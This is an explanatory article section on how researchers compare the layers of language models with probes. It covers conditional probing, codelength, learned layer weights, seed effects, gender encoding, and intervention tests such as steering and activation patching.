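This order is defensible, because if a layer makes words hard to recognise but tags easy to predict, the probe is probably using something more general than a list of words. But the subtraction can also lower a layer's score when the layer gains information. Suppose we attached the layer-0 vector to every layer-2 vector. The combined vector would contain everything that layer 2 does, so the real tags should be about as easy to predict as before. The random tags would become much easier to predict, perhaps taking about 300 kilobits as they do from layer 0, and the difference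 would fall from 602 kilobits to below 200.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested how far different criteria agree, using more than 10,000 probe configurations on vectors from a multilingual BERT. One criterion was selectivity, which is based on accuracy. Another, proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, was the drop in log loss when a probe gets real vectors instead of random ones. Zhu and Rudzicz report that the two "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this agreement high because accuracy and log loss correlate about as strongly (0.06 to 0.18) when both use the same baseline.

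All of these correlations are weak. They concern the ranking of probes for one representation, so they don't contradict the ELMo result, where accuracy and codelength agree once the baseline is the same. But they are a good reason not to assume the same agreement elsewhere.

### Giving every layer the same word information

Conditional probing deals with word identity in a different way. Instead of penalising a layer from which words are easy to recognise, Hewitt and colleagues give the probe that information whichever layer they are studying. They train two probes:

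1. The first gets a word's layer-0 vector joined to its vector from the layer under study.
2. The second gets the layer-0 vector joined to a string of zeros.

The score is the second probe's log loss minus the first's. It estimates how much usable information the layer adds to what a probe of that kind can already extract from layer 0.

This differs from the common practice of probing the two layers separately and subtracting one score from the other. Probed alone, a layer that encoded the correct tags only for ambiguous words such as "rental" would score worse than layer 0, because most words are not ambiguous. It would do very well in a conditional probe, where layer 0 would supply the information about the other words.

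Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes. The scores are in bits per label, and higher is better.

| Property | Separate probes, layers 1 / 2 | Conditional probes, layers 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 broad tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer English tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
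| Type of name | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

Layer 1 still leads on part of speech, but by 0.01 or 0.02 bits instead of 0.04. At least half of its lead therefore seems to have come from information already available in layer 0. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity, but not a ranking that puts layer 2 first.

The remaining lead is too small to rely on. The published figures have only two decimal places and don't include the spread between runs. They also contain some error, because layer 1's sentiment score is lower with the conditional probe than with separate probes. That can't happen with the best possible linear probes, since a probe can ignore the extra input. It is safer to call the two layers tied, especially for the finer tags.

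The method made a larger difference on RoBERTa, which has 12 layers above its word vectors. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers when measured with separate probes. With conditional probes, the information that layer 0 lacked stayed available much deeper into the model, and only the part that layer 0 already supplied faded. The method did not change the pattern across layers for names and sentiment.

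Of the three approaches, conditional probing best fits the question of where a model works out grammar from context. Its results still depend on the family of probes, and it does not measure how many examples a probe needs. Hewitt and colleagues note that it could be combined with codelength. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob would then have both layer 0 and the layer under study, and the score would be the number of bits saved compared with having layer 0 alone.

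### Why learned layer weights can mislead

Some studies train one probe on a weighted sum of all the layers instead of probing each layer separately. They take a layer's large learned weight as a sign that it holds much of the relevant information.

Fayyaz and colleagues object that a layer may get a large mixing weight only because its vectors are short, as in XLNet's layer 0. This casts doubt on Toshniwal and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 to link phrases that refer to the same thing. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them would reduce this problem.

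Even then, the weights would not be a score for each layer. If two layers hold the same information, training can split the weight between them in almost any proportion. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore probed every layer separately and measured its online codelength.

To summarise the results, they computed a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by compression:

centre = Σ (layer number × compression) / Σ compression

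This figure makes differences between models look small, because every layer has some compression, which pulls the average towards the middle. For grammatical relations, the published compressions give a centre of about 6.5 for BERT and 6.1 for XLNet, while equal compression at all 13 layers (numbered 0 to 12) would give exactly 6. The contrast is clearer in the full curves, where compression peaks at layer 8 in BERT and layer 6 in XLNet, then falls much further in XLNet.

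Fayyaz and colleagues also tested whether these curves predict results outside probing by training a classifier on each layer to judge whether one sentence follows from another. XLNet's earlier layers, BERT's middle layers and ELECTRA's later layers did best, which matches where each model's codelengths were shortest. This is evidence that codelength can help an engineer choose a layer. But the result still concerns how easily information can be extracted, since the classifier is another model trained on frozen vectors.

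### Does a ranking describe one model or a way of training?

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models differ because they were trained on different tasks. BERT and XLNet learn to recover missing words, so their last layers may return to details of individual words. ELECTRA learns to detect which words have been replaced, which may depend more on context. This explanation is plausible, but the study covers only one trained copy of each model, so it can't separate the effect of the training task from those of architecture or the pretraining seed.

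Further training can also change a ranking. When Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the sentence task, the codelength for grammatical relations at XLNet's final layer rose from 154 to 363 kilobits. BERT's best layer moved from 8 to 7, though its top two layers differed by only about 1%. A ranking measured before fine-tuning may therefore not hold for the version people use.

Van der Wal and colleagues have the models needed to test the effect of the pretraining seed. They probed ten models of each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on seven tasks using a variational code. Codelengths followed very similar paths during training at every size, with an average correlation of 0.98.

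But their probe combines the layers using learned weights. If the best layer were 3 with one seed and 5 with another, the weights could shift to match and the codelength might hardly change.

The study also shows why probing a single model can mislead. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and ended up performing worse than the rest. A researcher who probed only one of those two might mistake the effects of a failed run for a general property of the architecture.

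A direct test would measure codelength at each layer of all ten final models of one size, with several probe seeds per layer. If the order of two layers changed between probe seeds, the layers would be too close for the measurement to separate. If the order held across probe seeds within every model but differed between models, the ranking would describe each model reliably but not the training recipe. Van der Wal and colleagues have released the models, so the test would need no new pretraining.

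### A recent ranking by codelength

Researchers now use codelength to compare layers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, for example, used 396,347 short biographies to measure how easily a probe could predict each person's gender from the vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. For every layer, it included a baseline from a network with the same architecture and random weights.

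The paper's formula inverts the usual compression ratio, but its reported values, some above 20, fit only the usual ratio. Higher compression therefore means that gender is easier to extract.

In all the models, compression was highest at the final layer. At some late layers before it, the random network had clearly higher compression than the trained one, so subtracting the random network's compression would make a positive score there negative. The random network probably does well because biographies contain words such as "she" and "his", which random weights can pass on without having learned anything about gender.

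A model computes its final layer from the layers below, so any gender information in the final layer must already have been somewhere in the earlier vectors. The paper interprets the curve as models first suppressing this information and later reconstructing it, which can't be right if it means that the information was absent in between. The information was either in a form that was hard for the probe to learn or in parts of the layer that were not in the probe's input.

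In the same study, the researchers retrained BERT-base with more dropout to make it less biased. Its scores on three tests of gender bias all improved slightly, but gender also became slightly easier to extract, with compression at the final layer rising from 23.5 to 24.6.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared layers and also tested whether the encoded information is used. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning on a maths problem would end in a wrong answer. For each of nine models, they scored the candidate layers by AUROC on 100 problems and chose the best one.

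According to the text, the signal is in the upper layers, at 70% to 85% of the model's depth. In the full results, the best layer ranges from 25% of the depth in Phi-3.5-mini to 96% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it is within the 70% to 85% range in only three of the nine models. Some of this spread may be noise, because an AUROC near 0.7 measured on 100 problems has a standard error of about 0.05, so several layers could easily be equally good. The smallest model's chosen layer scored 0.918 on the problems used to select it but only 0.724 on 200 new ones.

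Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of two Qwen models. Their results were mostly negative:

- Pushing the vectors away from the probe's "error" direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing among 12 answers by probe score gave 62% accuracy with the smaller model, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to revise answers that the probe had flagged did not help.
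- Blending in vectors from a correct solution, in equal parts, reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The first three results support the narrower conclusion that the signal is not a convenient way to correct mistakes. The blending result is weaker evidence because blending made the output incoherent, and an intervention that breaks the whole computation can't show whether the model was using one particular part of it.

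One result points the other way. On problems that the larger model solved only some of the time, accuracy rose from 33% to 47% when the error direction was removed. These percentages would fit a test on just 15 problems, in which case the gain is two more correct answers. A larger test would be needed to tell whether the model uses this direction.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, are more cautious about where a model encodes information and whether it uses it. Their linear probes predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. In Qwen3-4B, the error fell through the middle layers and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. An earlier study with a nonlinear probe had found layers 8 to 15 most informative. Because their sweep covered only one model and one kind of probe, they describe the location as "dependent on the setup".

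They also tested an intervention, this time on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the probe's direction to the vectors at layer 24 made answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. The average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the intervention. The effect was erratic at layers 8 and 16. At layer 16, adding the direction at moderate strength made 67% of answers reach the limit of 1,024 tokens.

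This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that changing the vectors along this direction affects behaviour. Merzouk and colleagues don't claim that the model normally uses the direction when it generates text. They didn't compare it with random directions, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction. To test normal use, they suggest removing the natural variation along the direction, or replacing it with values from another answer, while the model generates text as usual.

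Such tests can also support a probe's result. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) trained linear probes on 54,204 galaxies and compared the layers of a 12-block model on 13,551 others. Activation patching, which replaces vectors in one run with vectors from another, then confirmed the location in block 1 that the probes had found. More probe seeds could have made the ranking more precise, but only an intervention could connect it to what the model does.
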